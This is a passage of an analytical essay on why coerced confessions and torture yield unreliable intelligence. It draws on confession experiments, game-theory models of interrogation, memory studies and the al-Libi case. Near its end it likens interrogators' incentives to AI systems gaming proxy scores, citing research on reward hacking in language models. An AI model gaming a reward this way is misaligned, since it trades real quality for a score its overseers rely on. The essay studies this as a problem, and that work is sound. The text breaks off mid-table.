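The arithmetic is right, but it was learning that the police had picked John out that raised the odds of his guilt, from 3 to 27. His confession then lowered them to 18. If he had stayed silent, they would have risen to about 40. Matthews's condition holds for the confession itself.

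Multiplying by nine also counts evidence twice if the 75 percent already reflects the evidence that led the police to John. De Macedo was right that selection matters, but it can weaken the inference as well as strengthen it. When soldiers raid a house and take everyone in it, as an Army major described in Iraq, the fact that a man is under interrogation is hardly evidence at all.

Stewart also identified the kind of evidence that can make a doubtful confession credible. If a suspect says where a body is and the police then find it there, guilt becomes much more likely, since an innocent person would be unlikely to know. Finding the body doesn't support the confession if the police found it before the suspect confessed, or if the questioners let the location slip.

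The same reasoning applies to detail in a prisoner's account. A prisoner who knows nothing can invent a safe house address as detailed as a real one, and the collector cannot yet tell the difference. The address becomes strong evidence only after somebody visits it and finds the safe house, because a prisoner who knew nothing would be very unlikely to guess the right address.

### An experiment with guilty and innocent students

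Researchers need to know who is guilty to measure a likelihood ratio for confessions. In a 1996 experiment, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel falsely accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, and 69 percent signed a confession. All the students were innocent, so the experiment could produce no true confessions to compare with the false ones.

Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, solved this by getting some participants to break a rule. They recruited 330 undergraduates and analysed the results for 296. Each student solved logic problems alongside an actor posing as another student, and was told to do some of the problems alone. The actor asked students in the guilty group for help with one of those problems, and most gave it, but did not ask students in the innocent group.

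An experimenter who did not know which group a student was in then accused the student of sharing answers, warned that the professor might treat it as cheating, and asked for a signed confession. If the student refused, the experimenter repeated the request up to three times. Some students heard only the accusation. With others, the experimenter also used minimization, expressing sympathy and offering excuses that made the offence seem less serious. He offered others a deal in which signing and returning for another session would probably settle the matter, but refusing would bring in the professor. With the rest, he used both tactics.

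The last column below applies the students' confession rates to a group in which one person in five is guilty, as in the 100-person example.

| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Likelihood ratio | Precision if 1 in 5 is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 66% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 56% |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 53% |
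| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 34% |

At the experiment's rates, about 14 out of 100 people would confess with no tactic and about 52 with both. These results come close to the invented figures for strong pressure, even though the experiment's tactics were mild and mostly lawful. The tactics also worked in the sense an interrogator would care about, since nearly twice as many guilty students confessed.

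Russano and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that the tactics affected innocent students more strongly than guilty ones. This is consistent with the falling ratio, because a tactic can be equally persuasive to everyone and still make confessions less informative. If 46 percent of guilty people already confess, their rate can little more than double, whereas a rate of 6 percent among innocent people can rise sixteenfold. As pressure pushes both rates towards 100 percent, their ratio approaches 1.

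The direction of these ratios is more reliable than their exact values. The four conditions included 148 innocent students, or about 37 in each, so the 6 percent who confessed without any tactic were roughly two people. Two more false confessions would have cut the ratio of 7.67 to about 4. The researchers also excluded 18 students who did not behave as their group required, such as those who refused to help the actor. Removing the least compliant students from the guilty group may have made guilty students seem more willing to sign, although the researchers reported that including the 18 did not change the pattern.

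The students were poor judges of the pressure. Innocent students reported more pressure when the experimenter used minimization (5.2 versus 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 10), but guilty students did not. The deal made no significant difference to either group's ratings. An interrogator who asks a suspect whether he felt pressured to confess may therefore learn little about how much to trust the confession.

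Other laboratories have obtained false confessions without the actor. In *Studying Confessions* (2023), 91 undergraduates had a chance to cheat on their own, and 17.9 percent of the innocent ones confessed, compared with 20.3 percent of all innocent students in the 2005 experiment.

### Twenty-nine experiments together

The most complete summary of this research is *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. It combines 29 experiments and sorts the questioning into three kinds. In accusatorial questioning, interviewers presume guilt and seek a confession through tactics such as minimization, exaggerating the offence or bluffing about evidence. In information-gathering questioning, they build rapport and ask for a full account. In direct questioning, the control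 condition, they ask questions without using either approach.

The review reports odds ratios, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of a confession are three times as high under one method as under the other, and a ratio of 1 means the odds are equal. If an interval includes 1, the results are consistent with no difference between the methods.

| Comparison | True confessions | False confessions |
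|---|---|---|
| Accusatorial against direct | 1.33 (0.85 to 2.10) | 3.03 (1.83 to 5.02) |
| Information-gathering against direct | 2.43 (1.29 to 4.59) | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78) |
| Accusatorial against information-gathering | 0.55 (0.29 to 1.05) | 4.41 (1.77 to 10.97) |

Suppose that direct questioning gets confessions from 50 percent of guilty people and 10 percent of innocent people, a likelihood ratio of 5. By the review's estimates, accusatorial questioning would get them from about 57 percent and 25 percent, lowering the ratio to 2.3. Information-gathering would get them from about 71 percent and 7 percent, raising the ratio to about 10. On these estimates, non-coercive interviewing can increase true confessions without increasing false ones.

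The evidence that accusatorial questioning increases false confessions is good, but weaker than the table suggests. Results varied a lot between experiments, and a statistical test suggested that studies with weak or contrary results may be missing, so the figure of 3.03 may be too high. The review's plain-language summary overstates the data in saying that information-gathering reduces false confessions compared with direct questioning, because the range for that comparison runs from 0.27 to 1.78, which includes an increase as well as a reduction.

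The estimates have also shrunk. The 2012 edition of the review found that accusatorial questioning increased both true and false confessions compared with direct questioning. Catlin and colleagues had more than twice as many experiments. On a common scale, the effect on false confessions fell from 0.74 to 0.29, and the effect on true confessions fell from 0.46 to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. A defender of accusatorial methods could have used the 2012 figures to argue for accepting more false confessions in order to get more true ones, but the newer figures show a much smaller gain in true confessions.

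Contradictions between a suspect's statement and the evidence can also help separate guilty people from innocent ones. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) combined experiments on when a questioner should reveal what the police already know. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and they did so more when the questioner held it back or revealed it gradually. The size of the effect is uncertain, since small studies may have inflated it. The questioners in these experiments were trying to increase the difference between the two groups' answers, whereas pressure to talk tends to reduce it.

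### Why real cases do not supply the ratio

The 2012 review also covered studies of real police interrogations, in which both accusatorial and information-gathering methods produced more confessions than direct questioning. The researchers could not establish who was guilty, so they could count the confessions but not tell which were true. The CIA had the same problem with its intelligence reports.

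Exonerations can identify false confessions, but only among wrongful convictions. According to Kassin and colleagues, false confessions played a part in nearly 30 percent of the American cases in which DNA tests cleared a convicted person, and 13 percent of the people in a larger national register of exonerations had themselves confessed. These figures don't measure the share of all confessions that are false, which Kassin and colleagues consider impossible to know.

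Mourtgos and Adams (2026), in *The Risk of False Confession Wrongful Convictions*, used Bayes' rule to try to estimate how often a lawful police tactic coincides with a wrongful conviction based on a false confession, and arrived at about 1 percent. They are right that collections of known failures exaggerate the risk by leaving out the interrogations that did no harm.

We can learn little about the tactics from their result, however. The median estimate, 1.30 percent, is almost the same as the 1.29 percent base rate they started with. Under Bayes' rule, the two match this closely only when the likelihood ratio is about 1, so the middle of their range of assumptions treats a tactic as no more common in these wrongful convictions than in other cases. They also counted convictions rather than statements, so their estimate excludes a confession that the police recognize as false before trial,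 and would exclude an invented plot that sends investigators to Montana.

### What no experiment can show about torture

No ethics board would let researchers torture volunteers, and Catlin and colleagues acknowledged that experiments cannot ethically reproduce some features even of ordinary police interrogation. Students in the 2005 experiment faced the threat of an annoyed professor. Applying its results to a man who has gone days without sleep and fears for his life extrapolates far beyond the data. If torture raises both rates towards 100 percent, there is reason to expect the likelihood ratio to keep falling, but nobody has measured either rate under torture.

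Some critics doubt that the experiments apply even to police interrogations. Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski (2024), in *False Confessions*, argued that a student accused of cheating faces a very different choice from a murder suspect, who risks years in prison by confessing. Russano and colleagues also expected lower confession rates in real cases. If the higher stakes mainly discourage innocent people from confessing, the ratio of true to false confessions could be higher in real interrogations than in the laboratory.

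Catlin and colleagues replied to this general objection by citing experiments in which accused students showed physical signs of stress, and one in which a threat of legal consequences produced a similar pattern to the academic threat. High stakes do not prevent false confessions. *Coercion, Trauma, and Grief in the Interrogation Room* (Drizin, Leo and colleagues, 2026) documented 22 people who falsely confessed to murdering a member of their own family. But a collection of false confessions cannot establish the ratio, because it leaves out the guilty people who confessed and the innocent people who held out under the same treatment.

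The objection about stakes also applies differently to torture. A murder suspect can weigh the relief of ending an interview against decades in prison. A prisoner under torture may have far more to gain by speaking at once, and inventing a plot may not hurt him until someone checks it.

The laboratory experiments also differ from intelligence interrogations in the kind of answer they seek. A student either signs a confession to one known accusation or refuses, while an intelligence prisoner faces open questions and can mix true names with false ones over months. The review left out how much information suspects gave because too few experiments had measured it. One of the 29 experiments, with 103 students, did imitate intelligence-gathering. The innocent students had only seen an actor break a minor rule by making a phone call, while the guilty ones had taken part in more complicated cheating.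 Both groups were more likely to confess under information-gathering than under accusatorial questioning, so a gentler method can also raise the rates of both true and false confessions.

Students also cannot stand in for the people Stewart had in mind. A confession under torture is evidence of guilt if a trained militant is more likely to confess than a frightened bystander, and evidence against guilt if the militant is less likely to. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be militants or bystanders.

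## Why people under pressure say what is expected

A prisoner under coercive interrogation usually wants it to stop, and the questioner decides when it stops. A questioner who is convinced that the prisoner knows about a plot hears "I don't know" as defiance and a story about the plot as cooperation.

Suppose the questioner eases off after 80 percent of the stories that fit his expectations and 10 percent of honest denials (these figures are invented). A prisoner who knows nothing is then eight times as likely to get relief by inventing a story that fits as by honestly denying knowledge. A prisoner who does know something faces the same choice whenever the truth isn't what the questioner expects.

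Anti-Dismal's *The economics of torture (updated)* (2009) summarises an article in which the economist Roger Koppl argued that torture produces reliable information only if the questioners can recognise the truth when they hear it and can make a believable promise to stop once they do. Koppl thought that governments could not meet these conditions. Other researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, to work out what happens when the conditions fail.

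### Schiemann's model

In *Tortured Logic* (2017), the political scientist John Schiemann worked out what follows from the assumptions of people who defend torture. The prisoner in his model is cooperative, resistant or innocent. A cooperative prisoner has information and will give it up to avoid torture, while a resistant prisoner has information but never gives it up. An innocent prisoner has none, but will lie to satisfy the interrogator if he can. The interrogator is either pragmatic, and would rather not torture, or sadistic. Schiemann analyzed what a pragmatic interrogator would do, but the prisoner cannot be sure he is facing one.

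Only the prisoner knows his own type. The interrogator also can't tell how much a talking prisoner is still holding back, and may mistake a valuable answer for a lie. The prisoner moves first and responds with valuable information or with something else, such as silence, trivia or a false lead. The interrogator then revises his opinion of the prisoner and decides whether to torture him.

The result also depends on how the interrogator asks. A prisoner needs knowledge to give the correct address of a safe house, but anyone can agree when the interrogator suggests it is at 10 Maple Lane. A prisoner who knows the house is somewhere else may be glad to agree. Since informed and uninformed prisoners both have reason to say yes, the likelihood ratio of that answer is close to 1.

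Schiemann found eight possible outcomes.

| What the interrogator gets | Type of question | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the prisoner knows | Open or leading | The interrogator believes him and stops |
| Part of what he knows | Open or leading | The interrogator wrongly believes that this is all, and stops |
| Everything he knows | Open | The interrogator thinks there is more and tortures him |
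| Part of what he knows | Open | The interrogator thinks there is more and tortures him |
| A "yes" that may mean nothing | Leading | The interrogator is satisfied and stops |
| A "yes" from someone the interrogator knows to be innocent | Leading | The interrogator accepts it and stops |
| Nothing | Open or leading | The prisoner doesn't trust the promise to stop, and the interrogator tortures him |
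| Nothing | Open or leading | The interrogator decides that he is probably innocent and does not torture him |

The prisoner tells everything he knows in only two of the eight outcomes, and in one of those the interrogator tortures him afterwards. The best outcome, in which the prisoner tells everything and the interrogator stops, requires three beliefs. The prisoner must believe that talking will end the torture. The interrogator must believe that a silent prisoner is probably hiding something, since otherwise the threat is empty. The interrogator must also believe that a prisoner who has talked has nothing left to tell. Because of the second belief, the interrogator will torture innocent people who have nothing to say.

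Schiemann drew the three beliefs as the edges of a cube, each running from 0 to 1. He argued that an interrogator who loses little by torturing will stop only when he is more than half sure that he has heard everything, and that the threat works on less than half of the scale of belief in the prisoner's innocence. The best outcome therefore fills less than a quarter of the cube, and Schiemann concluded that it would happen less than a quarter of the time.

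That conclusion is too strong. The size of a region gives its probability only if every combination of beliefs is equally common, but Schiemann thought an interrogator would rarely believe the detainee was innocent. Real interrogations would then cluster at the end of the scale where the threat works. Counting two good outcomes out of eight also assumes, without reason, that all eight are equally likely. The model is more convincing about what has to be true for torture to work than about how often it works.

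In a comment published with the article, Glenn Carle, a former CIA officer who interrogated a prisoner in the agency's programme, recognised the interrogator's side of the model. He wrote that his superiors treated an unanswered question as proof that the prisoner was withholding the answer. When he told them that the man often did not know, they took it as a sign that Carle had "fallen in love" with his detainee.

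Another commentator, the physician Hans Draminsky Petersen, argued that innocent prisoners can answer open questions by falsely accusing real people. Petersen is a former vice-chair of the United Nations body that works to prevent torture. Schiemann's model assumes that an innocent prisoner can't satisfy an interrogator who asks open questions. If Petersen is right, the model leaves out a large source of false claims, and an interrogator who avoids leading questions will still hear made-up claims.

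### Can a tortured person choose?

Dustin Howes, also a political scientist, objected to the whole approach in *Torture Is Not a Game* (2012), a response to an earlier version of the model. He argued that torture attacks the capacity to choose, so modeling it as a contest between two players who weigh their options misrepresents what torture is. He also thought that historians already had enough evidence to call torture a generally poor way to gather intelligence, and that officials might use formal models to improve torture.

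Schiemann (2012), in *Political Theory Is Not a Game*, answered with the testimony of Henri Alleg, whom French paratroopers tortured in Algeria in 1957. Alleg recalled that he was dazed but held on to one idea, to tell them nothing. When they threatened to torture his wife, he tried to work out whether they were bluffing. So he had a goal, at least two possible actions and beliefs about where each would lead, which is all the model requires. Schiemann added that the idea of a prisoner with no will came from torture's defenders, who imagined they could break a man until he did exactly what they wanted.

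Alleg held out and later wrote a book about it. People whose judgement collapsed are less likely to leave a clear account of their reasoning, so his testimony proves that some people go on choosing under torture, but not how many. Petersen thought most victims break down rather than bargain.

The mathematician Mark Hunacek (2016) raised a related doubt in a review of Schiemann's book *Does Torture Work?* He pointed out that the US Supreme Court had ruled a confession "not voluntary, but compelled" after police questioned a man for 36 hours without sleep. But game theory can also apply to involuntary choices. Someone held at gunpoint has no acceptable alternative to handing over his wallet, yet the robber can predict that he will hand it over.

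Howes and Schiemann both expected torture to produce unreliable statements. Their disagreement matters more to the question of whether anything can make those statements more reliable. A prisoner who is still weighing what to say will lie less if he expects someone to check his answers. CIA staff thought Khalid Sheikh Mohammed behaved this way, which suggests he was still making choices. Expecting a check will do little to improve the answers of a prisoner too exhausted or disoriented to follow the questions.

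### Why the questioner cannot keep his promises

In *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (2016), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely model an interrogation in which the questioner can check every answer, as the CIA rarely could. An informed prisoner can reveal a real location, while an uninformed one can give only a false address, which counts as no answer.

In each period the questioner demands some information and tortures the prisoner if he doesn't get it. A period of torture lowers the prisoner's payoff by *Δ* and the questioner's by *c*, both measured in the same units as the value of the information. The questioner's payoff falls because he finds torture repugnant, fears prosecution or could be questioning somebody else. At the start, he thinks the prisoner is informed with probability *μ*.

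Suppose first that the questioner could bind himself to a plan. To get information worth *y*, he would threaten torture for *y*/*Δ* periods, which makes resisting as costly to the prisoner as confessing. An informed prisoner would confess at once, and an uninformed one would suffer the full punishment. The questioner's expected gain would be

*y* × [*μ* − (1 − *μ*) × *c*/*Δ*]

If *μ* is 50 percent and the prisoner loses twice as much from torture as the questioner does, the gain is a quarter of *y*. This figure accounts for what the questioner loses by torturing people who know nothing, but not for what those people suffer.

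In practice the questioner can change his mind, and he has reason to break both halves of the plan. Once a prisoner gives a true answer, the questioner knows that the prisoner is informed and may have more to give, so he has reason to renew the threat. Baliga and Ely called this a ratchet effect. An al-Qaida manual that they quoted warns its readers that giving a little information will bring more torture.

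Silence gives him a reason to stop. If an informed prisoner would confess in a given period with probability *q*, then a period of silence changes the probability that the prisoner is informed to

*μ*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *μq*)

If *μ* is 50 percent and *q* is 40 percent, one period of silence lowers *μ* to 37.5 percent. After enough silence, the questioner expects to gain too little to justify continuing and gives up. An informed prisoner who foresees this has a reason to hold out.

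Baliga and Ely proved a limit on how many periods the questioner will go on torturing a prisoner who doesn't confess. It is the largest whole number *k* for which

(1 − *μ*) × [*c*/(*Δ* + *c*) + *c*/(2*Δ* + *c*) + … + *c*/(*kΔ* + *c*)] ≤ *μ*

With the same figures as before, the fractions are 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. Their sum must not exceed 1, so the limit is six periods. If the questioner starts out only 20 percent sure that the prisoner is informed, the limit is zero.

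The limit doesn't depend on how much the prisoner knows. It is measured in decisions, so a questioner who reconsiders every day can threaten at most six days of torture, and one who reconsiders every hour at most six hours. A six-hour threat can extract only the information a prisoner would give up to avoid six hours of torture. As the time between decisions shrinks towards zero, so does the value of torture to the questioner.

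A known deadline, such as the fixed time of the bomb that defenders of torture often imagine, makes matters worse for the questioner. In the model, he must wait until near the deadline, when the prisoner can see that little time remains for further demands. Having a harsher technique available can also weaken the threat of a milder one, because the prisoner expects that if he starts talking, the questioner will switch to the harsher one. If torture is illegal, small payments for checked information avoid the problem of talking leading to further demands, since a questioner who wants more must pay more.

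Unlike the model's questioner, CIA headquarters tended to read silence as concealment, so silence did little to weaken its threat. That removes one obstacle to getting information from a prisoner who has some, but it leaves a prisoner who has none with no hope of waiting out the pressure. If the questioner also can't check the answers, making something up becomes that prisoner's best chance of relief. The model is better at explaining why informed prisoners may stay silent than why prisoners tell false stories, because lying never brings relief in the model.

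### Invention and altered memory

A prisoner may also say something false because his memory has changed and he believes it. Unlike someone who knowingly invents a story and can withdraw it later, he will repeat the error sincerely. Expecting claims to be checked may discourage people from inventing them, but it can't restore his original memory.

Researchers usually can't compare what a person remembers of an interrogation with what happened. American military survival training is an exception, because instructors play the captors in a mock prison camp and researchers know who questioned whom. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered during exposure to highly intense stress*, tested whether trainees could recognise their interrogators. According to Police1, each trainee went through two sessions of about 40 minutes, one low-stress and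 one high-stress, four hours apart.

In a line-up, 30 percent of trainees correctly identified the interrogator from the high-stress session, compared with 62 percent for the low-stress session. When the trainees looked at photographs one after another, the figures were 49 and 76 percent. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New resource study finds high risk of error in eyewitness identification* reported that trainees who were certain of their choice were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts.

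In a later experiment, Morgan, Southwick and colleagues tested whether they could change what 861 trainees at a US Navy survival school remembered (*Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, 2013). Each trainee had faced a hostile interrogator alone for about half an hour and had to keep eye contact throughout. The researchers gave 158 trainees no false information and gave 372 a questionnaire with misleading questions. One question asked what an armed intruder had argued about with the interrogator, although there had been no intruder.

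Another 85 trainees saw a photograph of a stranger about an hour after the interrogation, while still in isolation. A researcher asked them to look at it, then asked whether their interrogator had given them food or a blanket, but never said that the man in the photograph was the interrogator. The remaining 246 watched a video of a lecture they had attended in the camp. The researchers had added weapons to the scene in two of the video's three versions.

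| False memory | Without false information | With false information |
|---|---|---|
| The interrogator wore glasses | 2.5% | 20% |
| The room had a telephone | 10% | 98% |
| The interrogator wore a different uniform | 22% | 85% |
| The interrogator had a weapon | 3% | 27% |
| The interrogator was one of the men in a set of photographs | 53% | 91% |
| Staff had weapons at the lecture (video with familiar staff) | 5% | 51% |

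None of the men in the set of photographs had interrogated any of the trainees, so every identification was wrong. Of the 85 trainees who had seen the stranger's picture in their cells, 65 chose him. The video was much less effective when it showed unfamiliar staff, and only 11 percent remembered weapons in that case.

Some of these figures may exaggerate the change in memory. The misleading question about the uniform offered a choice between two wrong descriptions, and the one about the telephone asked trainees to describe it. A tired trainee might have answered without remembering anything. Morgan and colleagues had no time to interview the trainees afterwards, and acknowledged that they could not tell altered beliefs from altered memories. Every group had been under stress, so the experiment can't show that stress made the trainees more suggestible.

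The 2004 study did compare levels of stress, but it tested memory for a face that trainees first saw during the stressful event. A prisoner questioned for intelligence mostly has to recall people and places from before his capture. Both experiments are therefore better evidence about what he will remember of his interrogation, including any names and pictures he was shown, than about what he will remember from before it. At some sites the CIA showed photographs to every prisoner, and a prisoner might later think he had seen a face at a training camp when he had first seen it in his cell.

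### Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi

Pressure led Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a Libyan who had trained fighters in Afghanistan, to make a false claim with far greater consequences. *Captured Libyan Reverses Previous Statement to CIA, Officials Say* (Priest, 2004) dates his capture in Pakistan to 11 November 2001. Most of the detail comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2006), which compared what American agencies had believed about Iraq before the 2003 invasion with what they found afterwards.

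While in the custody of a foreign intelligence service, al-Libi said that Iraq had agreed to train two al-Qaida associates in chemical or biological weapons, starting in December 2000. He said the two had left for Iraq and not returned, so he could not know whether any training had taken place.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, doubted the story soon after the CIA first circulated it. On 22 February 2002, the DIA noted that al-Libi could not name the Iraqis, the materials or the place. It thought he was probably misleading his questioners on purpose, and might be "describing scenarios to the debriefers that he knows will retain their interest". The DIA also thought that Saddam Hussein's secular government was unlikely to help an Islamist group it could not control.

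The doubts came and went over the following year.

| Date | Source | Treatment of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| February 2002 | DIA | Al-Libi is probably misleading his questioners |
| June 2002 | CIA paper | Iraq "provided" training; no mention that al-Libi did not know the result |
| July 2002 | DIA | Plausible, but second-hand and lacking detail; no mention of deliberate deception |
| September 2002 | CIA paper | Iraq "provided" training, but al-Libi did not know the result |
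| October 2002 | President Bush | Iraq has trained al-Qaida members in "poisons and deadly gases" |
| January 2003 | CIA paper | Credible, but al-Libi was not in a position to know |
| February 2003 | CIA director George Tenet, in an open hearing | Iraq has provided training in poisons and gases; no warning about the sources |

Secretary of State Colin Powell also made the charge in his presentation to the United Nations in February 2003, the month before the invasion of Iraq. In *Levin Says Newly Declassified Information Indicates Bush Administration's Use of Pre-War Intelligence* (2005), Senator Carl Levin compared the government's statements with the DIA's warning. He complained that officials had repeated the CIA's word "credible" but left out the agency's reservation about what al-Libi could have known.

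In January 2004 al-Libi told CIA officers that he had made it all up. He said he began lying in American custody, after questioners threatened to hand him to a foreign service and briefly made him sit on a cold floor. He decided to say whatever they wanted, and falsely claimed to be a member of al-Qaida. His treatment improved, but the Americans handed him over anyway. This is the broken promise that Baliga and Ely described, except that the information al-Libi gave was false.

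The foreign questioners then told him that the next topic was al-Qaida's connections with Iraq. He said he knew nothing about it and struggled to think of a story. After he was confined and beaten, he told them that three al-Qaida members had gone to Iraq to learn about nuclear weapons. He used real people's names so that he could remember the details and make them convincing. The questioners were pleased and gave him food. A few days later they returned to ask about biological weapons. He did not understand the term and could not invent an answer, so they beat him again.

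His account fits Petersen's criticism of Schiemann's model. In it, he was asked about a subject he knew nothing about, and he answered by attaching real names to an invented event. But his account does not fully explain the claim that reached Washington. He described making up a story about three men and nuclear weapons, while the CIA had reported two men and chemical or biological weapons. The foreign government denied using any pressure. He was also in custody when he recanted, and may have had his own reasons for doing so.

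In February 2004 the CIA reissued its reports to record that he had recanted. A CIA officer told the Senate committee that the agency believed he had fabricated information but couldn't determine which parts of the original statements or the recantation were true. Other evidence counts heavily against the original claim. The committee found no postwar evidence that the training had happened, and concluded that Saddam Hussein had refused all of al-Qaida's requests for material or operational support.

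Many critics of the war see this as a case of officials using torture to get the claim they wanted. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding al-Libi* called that "half the truth" and cited the DIA's view that al-Libi was deliberately misleading his questioners. Both explanations can be true, because a prisoner can intend to deceive his captors and also choose the lie most likely to end the pressure.

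It is harder to establish whether demand from Washington shaped the claim. Al-Libi said the foreign questioners raised Iraq, punished him for knowing nothing and rewarded him for a story. If this is true, their expectations determined what he said. But the committee's account of his interrogation does not identify any American official who asked them to raise the subject. They may have been passing on a question from Washington or following a suspicion of their own.

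American analysts reported some things the White House did not want to hear. The DIA recorded its doubts within days, and CIA analysts concluded that Iraq and al-Qaida had no "established, formal" relationship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq-Al Qaeda Link Discounted*. It is less clear why the CIA left out in June 2002 that al-Libi did not know the result, or why the DIA stopped mentioning deliberate deception in July. Either political pressure or careless editing could explain both omissions.

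The strongest evidence is about how officials used the claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney* describes a later Senate report, which found that the administration's statements about Iraq's weapons had largely matched the intelligence but that its statements about Iraq and al-Qaida had gone beyond it. The officials who made the case for war could benefit from al-Libi's interrogation without influencing it, because it gave them a supporting claim that they could repeat without the warnings attached to it.

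## Whether this is a case of proxy optimization

Al-Libi got food when he told his questioners a story they liked, so he had a reason to please them whether or not the story was true. The people who collected such stories may have had a similar reason to produce reports. Their work counts as proxy optimization only if all five of these premises hold:

1. The organisation wanted true and useful information.
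2. It watched the volume of claims or reports, and rewarded people for raising it.
3. Collectors could raise the volume by applying pressure.
4. Pressure lowered the share of claims that were true.
5. Collectors did not pay for the loss of accuracy.

### The evidence for each premise

Strong evidence indicates that both the CIA and the Army wanted true information. The CIA Office of Inspector General traced the change in methods to officers who had concluded that ordinary questioning would not produce the "actionable intelligence" they believed Abu Zubaydah had. In Iraq, General Sanchez was worried about how the Army was running interrogations, according to an officer's statement in The Torture Database, a collection of government documents. He ordered a site to get usable intelligence about 3,000 to 6,000 listed members of a militia loyal to Saddam Hussein, and invented names would not have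 helped him find them.

There is good evidence that superiors watched the volume of reports, but much less evidence that they rewarded it. The best new witness is an Army sergeant who joined Abu Ghraib's Detainee Assessment Board, which reviewed prisoners' cases, in October 2003. In a sworn statement posted by CUNY New Media Lab, the sergeant said that in the early months "methodology took second stage to volume of output", and that the focus on numbers put unqualified people in positions of power over prisoners. The statement supports David Monath's complaint to a newspaper, but the sergeant's job was to check the interrogators, which may have made the sergeant more inclined to criticise them.

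No known record ties anyone's pay or promotion to the number of claims or reports, either at Abu Ghraib or at the CIA. The recorded incentives are informal, such as a commander's approval or an end to his demands. People often respond to such incentives, but it is an inference that they did so here.

The evidence that pressure increased the number of claims is mixed. In the 2005 cheating experiment, it clearly raised the number of confessions. Abu Zubaydah, however, produced reports at about the same rate before and after the CIA coerced him. Another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, gave leads on his first day of interrogation, but the interrogators had used coercion from his arrival, so nobody knows what he would have said without it. A belief that pressure produced more claims would be enough to explain why collectors used it, but the number would have risen only if that belief was right.

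Experiments support the premise that pressure lowers precision, but they tested only pressure far milder than torture. The Montana story and al-Libi's retracted claim show that prisoners invented things under coercion. Nobody has accuracy rates for the same prisoners with and without coercion.

The last premise, that collectors were not penalized for errors, has fairly good support. The CIA never calculated how accurate its prisoners' claims were, so it could not hold anyone responsible for a decline in accuracy. Its medical office objected early on that the people applying the techniques also helped judge how effective they were. The sergeant said that interrogators at Abu Ghraib were under such constant pressure to produce that they had "no real opportunity to check their work".

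But errors did have some consequences for the interrogators. The assessment board questioned prisoners again after the interrogators had finished, and the sergeant said that some of the interrogation staff tried to get rid of the board. They would have had little reason to do so if its findings didn't affect them.

The weakest premise is that interrogators are rewarded for the number of claims they obtain. But a commander who demands reports and rarely asks whether they are true can create the same incentive as a bonus. Abu Ghraib in late 2003 fits that description better than the CIA programme does.

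### When more claims are worth less

Even if all five premises hold, pressure may still leave the consumer better off. Suppose a true claim is worth 1 and a false one costs 0.5, because somebody has to investigate it. In the example of 100 people, 20 of whom have the information, mild questioning produced 10 true claims and 4 false ones, and strong pressure produced 16 and 32. The values are

mild questioning: 10 − (4 × 0.5) = 8

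strong pressure: 16 − (32 × 0.5) = 0

A manager who only counts claims chooses the method that produces 48 over the one that produces 14, even though the method with 48 is worth nothing. These values leave out the prisoners' suffering and the fact that torture is a crime, so a positive value would not justify torture.

The result depends on the cost of a false claim. If it were 0.1, strong pressure would be worth 12.8 and mild questioning 9.6, and the two methods break even at a cost of about 0.21. It also depends on how many of the prisoners know something. With the cost back at 0.5, the values are:

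| People who know, out of 100 | Claims, mild | Claims, strong | Value, mild | Value, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 44 | 2.75 | −10 |
| 20 | 14 | 48 | 8 | 0 |
| 50 | 28 | 60 | 23.75 | 30 |
| 90 | 46 | 76 | 44.75 | 70 |

Strong pressure produces more claims in every row, but it produces more value only when at least 37 of the 100 people have the information. Abu Ghraib was far below that level. In another statement posted by CUNY New Media Lab, a chief warrant officer who managed interrogation operations there thought that less than 10 percent of the prisoners had any real intelligence value. The officer named Sanchez, Fast and Pappas among the commanders who had heard this. The CIA could argue that its prisoners belonged nearer the bottom of the table, though the values there would be lower for prisoners who, like Mohammed, mixed facts with inventions.

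Recent theory, mostly about AI systems that train on imperfect scores, gives more general conditions for harm. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses systems that copy what they did in attempts that succeeded on a proxy. Copying helps if the actions that do better than average on the proxy also tend to do better than average on the real goal, and it does harm if they tend to do worse. An interrogation team that copied the sessions that produced the most claims would therefore do harm in the cases in the top two rows of the table and good in those in the bottom two.

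A measure can also be inaccurate and still rank things correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. If pressure added five false claims to every prisoner's total, the best-informed prisoner would still have the highest total. In the 100-person example, the false claims are spread much less evenly, because they all come from people who know nothing.

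*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a measure as the sum of the goal and an error. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher values of the measure keeps raising the goal. In another case, the error can take extreme values, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for very high values of the measure then pushes the goal towards its minimum.

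Interrogation looks more like the harmful case. A prisoner knows a limited number of facts but can keep inventing claims, and the prisoner who knows least has the most need to invent. But nobody has measured how knowledge and invention vary among real prisoners, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Optimizing a proxy may also help at first and do harm only later. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied systems that generate several answers and choose one with a high score. They proved that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection for high scores gets stronger. When quality rises and then falls, they call the turning point the "hacking threshold".

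The cheating experiment roughly illustrates such a threshold. The table below applies its confession rates to 100 students, 20 of them guilty, again counting a true confession as 1 and a false one as minus 0.5.

| Tactic | Confessions | Value |
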